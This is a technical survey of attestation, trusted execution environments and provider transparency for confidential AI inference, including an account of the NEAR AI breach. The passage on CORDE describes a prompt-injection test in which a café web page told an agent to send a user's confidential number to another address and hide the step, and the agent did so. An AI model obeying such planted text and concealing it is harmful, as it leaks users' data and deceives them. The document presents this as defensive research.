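For an open model, the customer might look up the correct hash in the developer's signed list of files. But a quantized conversion has a different hash, and Liu and Tsai point out that users can't tell from the developer's signature which conversion to accept. A signature from whoever made the conversion doesn't show that they started from the developer's weights.

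An outsider has to repeat the conversion to establish that, and Liu and Tsai's survey found that publishers don't record enough information to do so. Their experiments show that the record needs to include even compiler settings. They quantized one model into four formats on an Apple computer and on a Linux machine with a different kind of processor. The two machines produced different files in three of the four formats until Liu and Tsai changed the compiler's rounding setting.

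The calibration data, which the quantization software uses to determine which weights matter most, was harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recalculated these statistics for another model from the same text that the publisher had used, but none of the 186 sets of values exactly matched the publisher's. Using the new values changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors (the arrays that hold its weights). Publishers therefore need to supply the original calibration file and record its hash.

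A verifier could instead accept a nearly identical conversion, but Liu and Tsai found this unsafe. To allow for ordinary differences between computers, their test had to tolerate small, randomly placed edits to as many as 0.2% of the weights, and a targeted attack needed far fewer edits than that. By slightly changing the numbers that represent one word, they made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests detected the change.

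Liu and Tsai recommend that the person who converts a model sign a list of every input and setting, and that independent rebuilders publish whether they got the same file. If nobody can repeat the conversion exactly, a TEE can carry it out and sign a report on it, as in an attested build. The designs by Schnabl et al. and Chantasantitam et al. both include such a step. Liu and Tsai tested only llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, but expect some conversion methods that run on GPUs to need this kind of attestation.

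### Committing to weights that outsiders cannot see

A provider can publish the hash of a closed model without publishing the weights. The hash doesn't even reveal the size of the file, which *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) says can be highly sensitive. If an attested service reports the same hash in March and in June, it had the same weights loaded both times. Two customers can compare hashes to check that they are using the same weights, and a provider can't switch to a cheaper model at busy times without the hash changing.

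The hash doesn't show which model it belongs to. The provider could have committed to the hash of a small model from the first day and sold that model under the name of a large one. In Imamura's words, the customer knows only that "something with this digest is running". A changed hash is also hard to interpret, because retraining the model and repackaging its files both produce a new one.

The hash is more informative if someone tests the weights and publishes the results with it. Companies rarely give outsiders the weights of their best models, and evaluators don't want to give companies their test questions. A TEE can run the tests on the weights without either side seeing the other's material.

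### Testing hidden weights inside a TEE

Schnabl and colleagues designed a system that links an evaluation to the model that later answers customers.

1. The provider and the auditor check the attestation of a newly started TEE. The provider then sends it the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions.
2. The TEE hashes all of these, runs the test in a sandbox and produces a single score, R.
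3. The hardware signs a report linking h_W, h(test code), h(questions) and R, and the TEE publishes the report in a transparency log.
4. The public service, which also runs in a TEE, takes the expected hash from the published report and stops if the provider tries to load different weights.
5. Each answer comes with an attestation that names the same hash and score.

The paper's prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B on CPUs in Amazon's Nitro trusted execution environment (TEE). It produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 for the unquantized model on a GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the TEE, $2.61 on the same number of CPU cores without a TEE, and $0.12 on the GPU. The TEE was about 48 times as expensive as the GPU, but the paper's headline figure is 21.7 times, which matches the cost of the CPUs without a TEE relative to the GPU.

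GPUs with their own TEE support greatly reduce the slowdown. McCann-Sayles and Verma, who work with Tinfoil, report tests by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights. Ordinary inference was 6.7% slower with the protection on. Inference was 33.4% slower when the testers also recorded the model's internal activity, mainly because their tool disabled a shortcut that reduces communication between the processor and the GPU.

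Schnabl and colleagues also suggest auditing a quantized copy and then deploying the full model, with an attestation that the copy was made from the full model. Their description of this audit as a valid approximation seems too generous. In their own tests, the quantized model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the full-precision model scored 58.9%, although a difference in context size may explain part of the gap. A score also applies only to the tested configuration. A provider could serve the same weights with a different system prompt, and a model might behave differently if it detected that it was being tested.

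The most realistic trial so far took place in the summer of 2026, when the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested Google's closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on private safety prompts (Trask, Messing and colleagues, *Double Blind Evals*, 2026). A 2024 trial with Anthropic had used only public material, including the old model GPT-2 (OpenMined, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*). The 2026 trial brought the weights and prompts together in a TEE on Google's cloud with an H100 GPU. Each side could hide parts of its code if the hidden parts called only approved functions that couldn't send data out.

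In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) state on Google DeepMind's behalf that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. AVERI couldn't fully verify this. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), some of Google's code was closed to inspection, outsiders couldn't reproduce the operating system's builds, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement.

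AVERI also could not see the weights, so it had to trust Google's claim that they were the ones customers use. The partners published no score for the model. Customers using Gemini through Google's Vertex AI could not have matched a published score to the weights used to answer their requests anyway, because Vertex AI didn't offer TEE-based inference through its API.

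## What does a measurement taken at load time leave unproved about the running service?

Hashes of code and weights describe the files as the machine loaded them, but a customer who sends a prompt three weeks later wants to know what the machine is doing now. Imamura notes that on both SEV-SNP and TDX, the launch measurement covers only the virtual machine's initial state.

To see what this leaves open, write S₀ for the machine's state at launch and xₜ for whatever reaches it at step t, such as a prompt, a setting, a file or an administrator's command. Then

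Sₜ = F(Sₜ₋₁, xₜ),

where F is the way the processor executes instructions. Attestation fixes S₀, and a genuine chip fixes F, but the launch measurement puts no limit on the x's. A matching measurement therefore guarantees good behaviour at time t only if the code in S₀ behaves well for every sequence of inputs that anyone could send it.

### Time of check and time of use

Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. Someone relies on a check after the thing checked has changed. An operator can exploit a very short gap of this kind by swapping a weights file after the software hashes it but before the software loads it.

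*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) describes the gap between checking and use in small devices such as electricity sensors. An attacker can change a sensor's software so that it reports false readings, yet the sensor passes every check because the attacker restores the genuine software just before each one. If the schedule is unpredictable, the malware can erase itself when the request arrives.

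An intruder in a CVM doesn't need to clean up before the next report, because the report repeats the measurement taken at launch. The sensor, by contrast, hashes its program memory again at each request. The client's nonce makes only the signature recent, so a client that asks for a new report every minute gets a new signature on the same measurement. IETF's *RFC 9334*, which sets out a general architecture for remote attestation, warns that the values in a signed report may be much older than the signature.

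### What can change after launch

Many settings differ between machines or change often, so operators supply them after launch, and a measurement taken at load time does not cover them. NEAR AI's gateway used to rely on a discovery address that the operator could rewrite. According to *Is private inference real yet?*, NEAR AI removed it in March and April 2026, which narrowed but did not close the gap on the gateway's side.

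A setting can also select between programs that are all genuine. Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), who present *WarpGuard*, a system for checking programs that run partly on a GPU, note that such software often ships with several model variants or levels of precision. In their example, an attacker replaces a robot's obstacle detector with another legitimate model that rarely reports an obstacle. An AI service with a full-precision and a 4-bit copy of its model in the same measured image could likewise switch to the 4-bit copy at busy times without changing its measurement.

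Providers can extend attestation to some of these settings. In the container system that Shiina and colleagues use, the attestation covers a policy that fixes which container images may run, the commands that start them and the disks they can access. Measured software can also report a setting over the attested connection for the client to judge.

New code can also be loaded after launch. *PS-UIE* (Mao and Chang, 2026), a design for checking programs inside CVMs, lists kernel modules, newly started programs and libraries loaded on demand. Inference engines also compile GPU kernels while they run. Code in interpreted languages is harder still to distinguish from data. A Python program is a text file, so the operating system detects only a measured interpreter reading data.

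Some engines accept new weights over the network, which lets developers update a model without restarting the service. A disk check such as dm-verity would not detect weights that arrived this way.

An attacker can also make the measured code misbehave without adding to it. If a program writes past the end of a block of memory, it may overwrite a return address, which tells the processor where to continue when a function finishes. An attacker who controls the overwritten value can run fragments of the existing program in a new order, while every byte of code still matches its hash. Lindenmeier and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this is possible on GPUs. They add that NVIDIA's GPU memory is not marked to separate code from data, so the GPU can execute whatever a program has written there.

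Even code that works as its developers intended can do things that users would not want. A CVM does not limit what its software sends over the network, and AI agents need to send data out to search the web or call other services. In a test by Shiina and colleagues, a user gave an agent a confidential reference number, asked it to keep the number from external services, and then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to send the number to another address and not to mention this step. The agent obeyed and replied with only the opening hours, though nobody had changed any software or exploited a memory error.

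Engines can also reveal to one customer what another has asked, because they save time by reusing stored intermediate results when a new prompt begins like an earlier one. Shiina and colleagues avoid this by separating the stored results by user, a setting that a customer would have to know to look for.

### Registers that software can extend

Extendable registers such as TDX's can record some of these later changes. Ortiz (2024), who proposes Linux support for them in *tsm*, points out that the host cannot reach these registers. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture can use one to keep a log of files. The kernel hashes a file, adds its path and hash to the log, and extends the register with the new entry. The client later replays the log, compares the result with the signed register value, and decides whether to accept each file.

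An intruder can't delete an entry from the register without detection, but the register can't ensure that an entry is added in the first place. Each layer of software depends on the layer beneath to record it accurately. If the kernel logs a program that then exploits a flaw to take over the kernel, the program's entry stays in the log, but the intruder controls what the kernel records from then on. An attack that arrives as a network request may involve no file to record, in which case even an uncompromised kernel would add no entry.

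Mao and Chang try to reduce this dependence by moving the hashing out of the kernel. SEV-SNP can divide a CVM into privilege levels, and their monitor runs at the highest, above Linux. Before Linux lets a program file execute, it calls the monitor. The monitor itself reads the code from memory, looks up the hash in a signed policy, and allows or refuses execution. It also logs the decision and extends a register with a hash of the log record.

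With the policy enforced, starting a program took 1.11 times as long for 4 kilobytes of code and 9.19 times as long for a megabyte. An inference server starts its programs and then runs for days, so the delay would probably be acceptable. The limited coverage is a bigger problem. Linux still has to call the monitor, and Mao and Chang assume that it does, so an intruder who controlled the kernel could skip the call. The monitor checks files of machine code but not Python scripts. It also prevents programs from turning ordinary memory into executable code, which is a good defence against injected code but would block some tools that compile code as they run.

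### The breach at NEAR AI

In November 2026 an intruder ran their own code on one of NEAR AI's attested inference servers. Miller traces the break-in to two flaws. NEAR AI serves models with SGLang, an open-source inference engine whose function for updating weights can run code contained in the data it receives. Operators are supposed to protect that function with an administrator's password, but NEAR AI's configuration set none. Only a proxy kept outside requests away from the function, and the proxy was also flawed. The intruder got a request through it between 6 and 8 November.

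NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that on 8 November the intruder could have observed requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. From that server they reached other parts of the company's infrastructure. They downloaded account details for about 100 users and took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older deployment outside the TEE. Logs also exposed two customers' access keys. NEAR AI found no sign that the intruder had opened conversations stored in its chat product or files uploaded to it. The company fixed the flaw on all its inference servers and replaced its credentials.

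The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI* (2026) reported on 10 November that NEAR AI had not said whether the affected server handled chats from Leo, the Brave browser's assistant, which uses NEAR AI's service. The company also had not said whether it had contacted the people whose requests passed through the server that day.

A customer who checked the server's launch measurement during the attack would have had no reason to refuse the connection. The chip was genuine, and the provider had loaded the software it had published. But that software contained the flaws. Anyone could see in NEAR AI's public configuration files that the password was missing, and volunteer reviewers had already noticed the unprotected functions there. The intruder's code arrived after launch, so the measurement didn't include it. Encryption didn't help either, because an engine has to read a prompt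 to answer it.

The attestation still helped people work out what had happened. This was what Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues call a corrupt instance, so the measurement identified the exact version that the attacker exploited. Because that version was public, an outsider like Miller could explain the cause.

Outsiders can verify what NEAR AI loaded, but on 8 November one of its servers was also running something else. NEAR AI's report therefore claims too much when it says that its code and configurations remain public "so that anyone can verify what is running".

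### Hardening the image and checking again

A provider can limit what an intruder can do by mounting the machine's file system read-only and leaving unneeded programs out of the image, such as a shell (the program that accepts typed commands), a package manager and debugging tools. Shiina and colleagues use read-only file systems and keep temporary files in memory, mainly so that the service doesn't write readable data to disks that the host controls. Reviewers also have less to read when the image is small.

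These steps make lasting changes harder, but an attack can run entirely in memory. Removing the shell achieves little if the engine is written in Python, because an attacker can use the interpreter to do most of what a shell does.

Another approach is to measure the software again while it runs. *PDRIMA* (2025), a design for Arm's TrustZone TEEs, rehashes running components at set intervals. It covers only the parts of a program that should never change, so it would miss an attack on the program's working data. It would also miss an attack that finished between two checks.

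De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon address the time between checks with a small circuit that records when program memory last changed. The attestation covers that record, so the verifier learns how long the current software has been in place. They designed the circuit for simple processors with about 64 kilobytes of address space, where all code sits in one fixed region. An AI server loads libraries and compiles GPU kernels during normal operation, so the verifier would learn much less from a record of the last change.

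Providers can also restart their machines often from the measured image. This removes an intruder whose code is only in memory, but the intruder can return until someone fixes the flaw that let them in.

### Attesting the path through a program

Control-flow attestation reports the route that a program took through its own code. An early system, *C-FLAT* (2016), condenses the route into a single fingerprint. In simplified form, each time the program moves to a new block of instructions, the system calculates

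hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, blockᵢ),

and the verifier compares the final value with those of permitted routes. The number of routes grows quickly. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no branches has 2³⁰ of them, more than a billion, so nobody can list the permitted values in advance. *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (2026) reports that most recent systems therefore send the verifier the whole route. The verifier then checks each step against a control-flow graph, a map of the jumps that the program may make.

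Older systems also relied on a possibly compromised device to send the evidence of its own compromise. Some newer systems interrupt the program and transmit the record regardless. Either way, the verifier learns about a violation only after it happens. *HPCCFA* (2026) contrasts this with control-flow integrity, which blocks certain attacks as they happen, for example through a feature of Intel's processors.

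WarpGuard is the first system to follow a CPU program and its GPU kernels together. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, so WarpGuard makes one record for each group of 32 threads that execute the same instruction. It also records which kernel the CPU program launches at each point and with how many threads. This record would reveal the swapped model in the robot example.

Lindenmeier and colleagues tested WarpGuard by reproducing a memory error that diverted a GPU kernel into a function that added 10, rather than 1, to a value. That function was part of the genuine kernel, so hashing the code could not have revealed the attack. WarpGuard detected it because the map contained no jump from the first function's return to the second function.

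In tests of eight image-processing networks on a small NVIDIA board for robots, recording the route at the level of functions reduced throughput by a factor of 1.9 to 6.9, and recording every block reduced it by a factor of 15.5 to 120. The paper calls these overheads moderate, which may be fair for a robot with computing power to spare. A commercial AI service would need about two to seven times as many GPUs to handle the same traffic, even if it recorded only functions. Most of the slowdown comes from the software tracing tools. CPUs have hardware that can trace a program with less than 5% overhead, but NVIDIA's GPUs have no publicly available equivalent.

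WarpGuard also depends on the operating system and the GPU drivers being trustworthy, and it doesn't cover injected code or most attacks that change a program's data without changing the route it takes through its code. The prototype collects the CPU's route but doesn't check it, and somebody has to inspect the kernel launches by hand. WarpGuard would probably have missed the break-in at NEAR AI, because an interpreter running an attacker's script still follows permitted routes through its own code.

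### Recording what leaves the machine

A service can instead control where users' data leaves it. CORDE, a system by Shiina and colleagues, keeps everything derived from a prompt inside the TEE unless the service first records a declaration. The declaration contains the exact data and names the user, the recipient and the reason.

1. The service labels the prompt, and anything it computes from the prompt, with the user's identity. Application code can open a labelled value only inside marked blocks, and an automatic checker looks for hidden ways out of those blocks, such as writing to a file.
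2. Before a web search or another external call, the service sends a declaration to a log that runs in a separate TEE.
3. The log stores the declaration under the next number in that user's sequence and confirms that it has done so.
4. The service sends the data, and only to the recipient in the declaration.
5. The user later requests their records and includes a nonce. The log signs the nonce and the latest number, n, and the user checks that every record from 1 to n has arrived.

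In the café test, the log included the request containing the confidential number, so the user could discover what the agent's reply had left out. A second agent then read the saved conversation inside the TEE and identified the web page as the source of the instruction. It reported this to the provider without revealing the number.

Shiina and colleagues measured the delay on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks in simulated versions of apps such as Amazon and Spotify. Over 723 tasks, the average time rose 0.44%, from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds. The agent completed 13.28% of the tasks with or without CORDE. All 13,402 requests that reached the simulated apps matched a declaration in the log.

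The percentage is so low partly because the model was slow. Each declaration took about 43 milliseconds, and an average task needed 18 to 19 of them, or 0.8 seconds in total. If a faster agent made the same calls in 15 seconds, the declarations would add about 5%, which most users would still accept.

CORDE records leaks but does not prevent them, and in the café test the number had already leaked before the user could check. A provider could also encrypt the data it declares so that only it can read them. Shiina and colleagues assume that providers won't do this, because the strange record would remain and others could question it.

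A more serious limit is that CORDE relies on the inference engine to communicate only within the service. The intruder at NEAR AI took over this component. Someone with the same access to a CORDE server could try to send prompts outside the service without declaring them, and the log would still look complete to every user.

### What the operator can still do unseen

No measurement can be trusted if the chip is compromised or an attestation key has leaked. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that in the DDRop attack of September 2026, researchers used a circuit board costing under $200 to overwrite a TDX machine's launch measurement, so an attacker's machine could pass as a trusted one.

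If the hardware is sound, load-time evidence still restricts the operator. The operator has to start from the published state S₀, rather than any state they choose, such as one with software that copies every prompt to a disk. From there, they can reach only the states that some sequence of inputs leads to. To read prompts secretly, they need a setting or a flaw in the published code, which outsiders can also look for. Miller similarly argues that open code with attestation turns a provider's promise not to keep prompts into something that others can check.

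How much a load-time measurement restricts the operator depends on what the code accepts after launch. It restricts the operator strongly if the code is a small program that takes a prompt and returns an answer. NEAR AI's engine had a function that could run whatever code it received, so the engine could end up in almost any state. A password on that function would have kept out strangers, but not an operator who knew it. To protect prompts from the operator as well, the provider would have to remove the function from the measured software or make it unable to run new code.

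## What do AI providers publish about the software behind their attested services?

NEAR AI had published its server configuration, so outsiders could see that a dangerous function in its inference engine had no password. Customers of most AI services can't inspect the software that closely. They get a hash in an attestation report, and how much they can learn from it depends on what the provider has published about the software.

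The table compares five services that customers can already use. Each date refers to the latest evidence for that cell, and "unclear" means public accounts of the service don't settle the point.

| Service | Source released | Reproducible build | Images downloadable | Measurements in a public log | Client refuses unlisted software | Outside audit published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Parts (June 2026) | No (June 2026) | Yes (June 2026) | Yes (June 2026) | Yes (June 2026) | Server set-up only (June 2026) |
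| Meta Private Processing | Not in full (2025) | Not fully (Dec 2025) | Yes (2025) | Yes, in a third party's ledger (2025) | Yes (2025) | Yes, two (2025) |
| Google Private AI Compute | No (June 2026) | No (June 2026) | No (June 2026) | Yes (Sept 2026) | Promised (Sept 2026) | Yes (Nov 2025 and Sept 2026) |
| Cohere Model Vault, encrypted tier | Planned (Sept 2026) | Not without the source (Sept 2026) | Unclear (Sept 2026) | No, registered with Intel (Sept 2026) | Left to the customer (Sept 2026) | Awaits the source (Sept 2026) |
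| Tinfoil | Yes (2026) | Yes, for the CVM image (2026) | Outsiders can rebuild them (2026) | Yes (2026) | Yes (2026) | Unclear (2026) |

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests that need a larger model than an iPhone or other Apple device can run. Apple records the measurements of its server software in a public transparency log. According to EY's *Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026), devices can send private requests only to servers whose measurements are in that log.

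In October 2024 Apple released the Virtual Research Environment, a set of tools for examining the server software on an ordinary Mac. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes what a researcher can do with it:

1. List the software releases and check that the log is consistent.
2. Download the binaries for any release.
3. Start that release in a virtual machine.
4. Send prompts to a demonstration model.
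5. Change the software or attach a debugger to see how it behaves.

Ordinary programs run in the virtual machine exactly as they do on a PCC server, but Apple had to adapt the kernel and the boot process. A researcher who finds no flaws in the adapted kernel therefore still has to examine the production one. Because the virtual machine uses demonstration models, researchers can test Apple's code in it but can learn little about the models that answer real requests.

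Apple also released the source code of a few components, under a licence that limits its use. These components include the code that creates and checks attestations, the program on the user's device that enforces the log check, and a filter that limits what a server can write to its logs. They are sensible choices because a fault in any of them could expose prompts or let a device accept the wrong server.

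Researchers can learn a lot from the binaries even without the rest of the source. They can hash an image and confirm that the log lists it, compare two releases and study the differences, or watch which network connections the software opens. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* promises that the system has no privileged interface through which staff could bypass its protections, and no way to add one by loading more software. Anyone can search the images for such an interface, and finding one would show that the promise had been broken.

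Failing to find a backdoor proves much less than finding one. Compiled code lacks most of the names and comments that explain what a program is for, and a backdoor can be as small as one changed instruction. Apple also doesn't publish enough for researchers to rebuild the images and confirm that they match the published source. Someone who reads the source of the log filter must either trust that Apple compiled the running filter from it or reverse-engineer the running filter to check.

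*OpenPcc* concludes that outsiders can confirm what PCC runs but can't reproduce it. Even that confirmation depends on Apple, which makes the chips, certifies them and operates the service. If Apple's hardware reported a false measurement, the images and the log would not reveal it.

Apple pays for reports of flaws. Its 2024 list of rewards offered up to $1,000,000 for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code with any permissions, $250,000 for a remote attack that obtains a user's request data, and $100,000 for running unattested code from a privileged position in the network. The programme has produced at least one serious finding, a flaw in the software that sets up PCC servers. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (July 2026) describes the flaw, which one of the security company's researchers found with the Virtual Research Environment. In the published source code, a function that should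 have validated part of the configuration was empty, which helped to explain the flaw. Apple awarded $150,000 for the finding.

EY's audit covers a different part of the system, Apple's controls over setting up the servers between May 2025 and April 2026. These controls include checking each server's measurements against the log before Apple issues that server's certificate. EY gave no opinion on the integrity of the AI service itself, and a notice at the front of the report says ordinary readers may not rely on it.

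In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, using Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company will publish all the binaries for this version and let researchers work on live servers in a research mode, which would avoid the problem of the adapted kernel. These were promises at the time, and Apple said the full set of protections would arrive gradually during a summer preview. EY's audit period had ended before the announcement.

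The Google version partly addresses the objection that Apple vouches for its own hardware. Apple says attestation relies on at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data if compromised. A false report would then require those vendors to all fail or collude. The older servers use Apple's own chips and don't have this separation.

### Meta and Google

Meta's Private Processing runs AI features for WhatsApp, such as message summaries, on Meta's servers. Meta puts its CVM images and their digests in a ledger operated by a third party, and WhatsApp checks the attested measurement against the ledger before it sends a message. Meta would need the ledger operator's help to remove an entry. It also uses TEEs from outside chip makers, so unlike Apple, it doesn't certify its own hardware.

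Researchers have much the same opportunities and difficulties with Meta's images as with Apple's. In 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits audited Meta's system and rated the lack of reproducible builds a high-severity problem. Meta had made some progress by December, but outsiders still couldn't fully reproduce the builds.

Google at first published less about Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models for features on Pixel phones and other products. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) offered an outside audit and a ledger to which Google adds each program's digest before the program serves any traffic. The auditor, NCC Group (2025), reviewed the ledger's design and the source code of the server that first receives requests. Google did not release that source code or the binaries to the public.

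A ledger that contains only digests lets an investigator who later obtains a program check whether Google had listed it, but until then there is nothing to inspect. In the 2025 design, Google's infrastructure checked each server against internal reference values and gave it a secret key if it passed. The user's device then looked for proof that the server held the key, so for much of the system the device relied on Google's own check.

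In 2025, Google promised to let experts inspect the attestation evidence for Private AI Compute, make more binaries and code available for inspection, and include the service in its rewards for security researchers. It announced progress on 23 September 2026 in *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (Google DeepMind, 2026). *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company published an updated technical brief, a tamper-proof record of its server software and new audit results. Google said that devices "will be able to verify" the software before sending data.

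The future tense suggests that devices did not yet enforce the record. *OpenPcc* describes Google's claims as hard to verify, but it appeared in June, before the September changes. Its comparison is also inconsistent about Google, because the table gives Private AI Compute full marks for separating the operator from the party that vouches for the hardware, while the text says that Google fills both roles.

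### Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere

The companies best known for their models have mostly published designs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out principles for confidential inference in June 2025, but the document does not describe a service that customers could check.

The paper also treats the customer and the model's owner differently. The owner must be able to confirm which software uses the weights and audit where that software sends them. The same checks are optional for the customer's prompts. The paper acknowledges that a customer without them has to trust the model's owner as well as the cloud company. A company that built only what the paper requires would protect its weights well, but its customers would be unable to verify how it treated their prompts.

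On 25 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a pilot of Private Inference with a small group of business customers. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that OpenAI's product page lists it as an alpha release, with no date for general availability. OpenAI says that outsiders can verify the security of the protected machines, but few people can test this claim yet.

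A related system, Private Safety Processing, looks for misuse across many requests without showing their contents to OpenAI's staff. OpenAI introduced it in August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), while testing it with early customers, and promised a technical white paper for September. Miller links to the finished paper in November. OpenAI says it receives only the category and severity of an alert. Readers can use a white paper to judge whether that design is sensible, but to check whether a particular server follows it, a customer needs a measurement and the software that the measurement identifies.

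Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, released an encrypted version of its Model Vault service on 16 September 2026. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere has registered its reference values with Intel's attestation service, which confirms that a machine matches them when it starts. Cohere says each answer comes with an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens for each request or only at startup.

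Intel's involvement prevents Cohere from announcing one configuration and running another under the same registered values, but it doesn't show what the approved software does. Cohere plans to release the whole serving stack as open source so that auditors can check that it doesn't log or export data. Until then, customers can't fully verify Cohere's statement that nobody at the company can see their data.

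A public log would be especially useful for this service because each Model Vault customer has a separate deployment. Cohere could give one customer different software without changing anyone else's. With a log, other customers and auditors could at least see that an unusual version existed.

### Services built on public code

Of the five services in the table, Tinfoil publishes the most, and auditors can rebuild its CVM image. Confer, a chat service from Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike, takes a similar approach. In early 2026 it released the source code for its proxy and virtual machine image with a reproducible build, and it records signed releases in a transparency log.

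NEAR AI and Phala both use dstack, an open-source system for running containers in CVMs that Phala helped to develop. Both had problems in 2026: NEAR AI's gateway had no list of permitted configurations, and Phala's breached server was running in a developer mode. These problems had little to do with secrecy. Customers can use the public code to learn what should be running, but someone still has to reject everything else.

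Miller describes how outside auditors match the public source code to an attested measurement, then check public logs of certificates and code changes to find out what ran on a given day. With these logs, auditors can investigate a breach after the provider has replaced the server. Some customers reach these services through a reseller such as Venice, which can forward an encrypted prompt without being able to read it.

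Confident Security, a start-up, offers software called OpenPCC for others to run. OpenPCC's client checks that the attested software is in a transparency log. Each log entry contains the hash of a server's file system and a link to the matching image, and dm-verity enforces the hash. The academic *OpenPcc* is a separate project, a prototype that its developers tested with the small model Llama-3 8B. It combines evidence from the makers of the CPU and the GPU so that the service's operator doesn't have to vouch for its own hardware.

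sol pbc publishes the source of its client, the journal application that checks its servers. jer and extro announced a security white paper for the service in November 2026 that covers the gaps the company knows about as well as the protections.

### Should providers release the source?

*OpenPcc* argues that end-to-end encryption and the deletion of user data are only "policy claims" unless outsiders can rebuild the running program. On this view, a customer who receives an attestation of code they haven't seen must still trust the provider as much as they would without it.

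That criticism is true of a bare hash that the provider can change at will, but it is too harsh on Apple and Meta. A logged measurement commits them to software that they have shown to everyone, and researchers can search the downloadable images for evidence of a lie. The source code would still make that search much easier, and a reproducible build would let reviewers confirm that the source matches the images.

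Providers have three main reasons to withhold their code. The first is that competitors could copy software that gets more answers out of each GPU, which is worth a lot of money. Apple and Meta have already accepted part of this risk by publishing binaries, which competitors can study, though with more effort than source code.

A provider could also keep its inference engine secret and publish only the code around it that decrypts prompts, controls the network and writes logs. Google and AVERI used a similar arrangement in their trial, where hidden code could call only approved functions. This would be harder to get right for a public service, because the engine has to read prompts and return answers. An engine designed to leak data could save one customer's prompt and include it in the answer to an accomplice. The published code would have to prevent this, perhaps by running a separate copy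 of the engine for each customer and erasing it afterwards, which would use more memory and cost more.

Licences are a simpler obstacle. A provider can't release source code from NVIDIA or any other supplier that refuses permission, but it can release its own code on terms that protect its business. Reviewers need permission to read the code, build it and publish what they find, but not to run a rival service with it. Apple's limited-use licence separates the two, although Apple hasn't released enough code for anyone to repeat the build.

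The remaining worry is that publishing source code helps attackers. At NEAR AI, an intruder got in before anyone fixed the publicly visible weakness, while at Apple a researcher found the empty validation function and collected a reward. Published code seems to help whoever acts first, so a provider that publishes its code also needs to fix flaws quickly and give people a reason to report them. Keeping the source secret may delay attackers less than it used to. Miller describes a recent wave of AI-assisted attacks on inference providers, and AI tools can also help attackers read compiled code.

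Software that detects misuse is the hardest to make public. Publishing OpenAI's detection methods would let people planning an attack practice until they no longer triggered an alert. But if the methods stay secret, customers can't tell what the software flags or whether an alert could include part of a prompt.

OpenAI could reduce the conflict by keeping the detector secret but publishing the small program that sends the alerts. If that program allowed 16 categories and 4 levels of severity, there would be 64 possible alerts, so even a detector designed to leak data could convey at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits through the contents of each one. It could convey more through the number and timing of alerts, so the published program would also have to restrict both. Apple has used this kind of limit in PCC, where a fraud check passes on eight bits of information. As of late 2025, Apple had not said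 what those bits contained.

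## What has independent review of these services found and missed?

Publishing code and measurements protects users only if somebody examines them. Miller, who reviews attested AI services as a volunteer, says the basic method is to look for places where the operator could change what a machine runs, or what it can reach, without the change appearing in the attestation. A reviewer does roughly the following.

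1. Fetch the service's attestation and check its signatures.
2. Find the published code or image that gives the attested measurement.
3. List everything else the machine accepts while it starts and runs, such as settings, files, network addresses and the host's description of the hardware.
4. Work out what the operator could do by changing each of these.

A program can fetch and match attestations every day, but working out what someone could do with an unmeasured setting takes judgement. Many of the serious findings so far have come from that kind of analysis.

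### Professional audits

Two security firms, NCC Group and Trail of Bits, have audited Meta's Private Processing. Trail of Bits audited it before launch and found 28 issues, eight of them high severity. Its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains four of the issues in detail.

| Weakness | What an attacker could have done | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|
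| The machine loaded settings after the measurement | An insider could use a setting to load an extra library that copied every message | Allow only safe characters, and refuse settings known to be dangerous |
| The measurement left out the ACPI tables, in which the host describes the hardware | A malicious host could invent a device with access to the machine's memory | A new boot loader checks the tables, and tampering changes the measurement |
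| The client believed the security patch level that the firmware reported | Compromised old firmware could claim to be up to date | Read the patch level from AMD's signed certificate |
| The attestation report contained no nonce | Someone who broke into one machine once could reuse its report and keys on a fake server indefinitely | Include a random value from the client's connection |

In all four cases, the client would have accepted the attestation. Trail of Bits thinks Meta could have caught many of the issues by testing what happens when a component misbehaves, and expects other services to repeat these mistakes.

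Meta fully resolved 16 issues before launch, partly addressed four, and did not fix eight. Those eight were all of low or informational severity, and Meta explained in the published report why it did not fix them. The lack of reproducible builds must be among the four partly addressed issues.

Google has not released the source code that NCC Group read for its 2025 review of Private AI Compute, so other reviewers can't repeat the work or look for what NCC Group missed.

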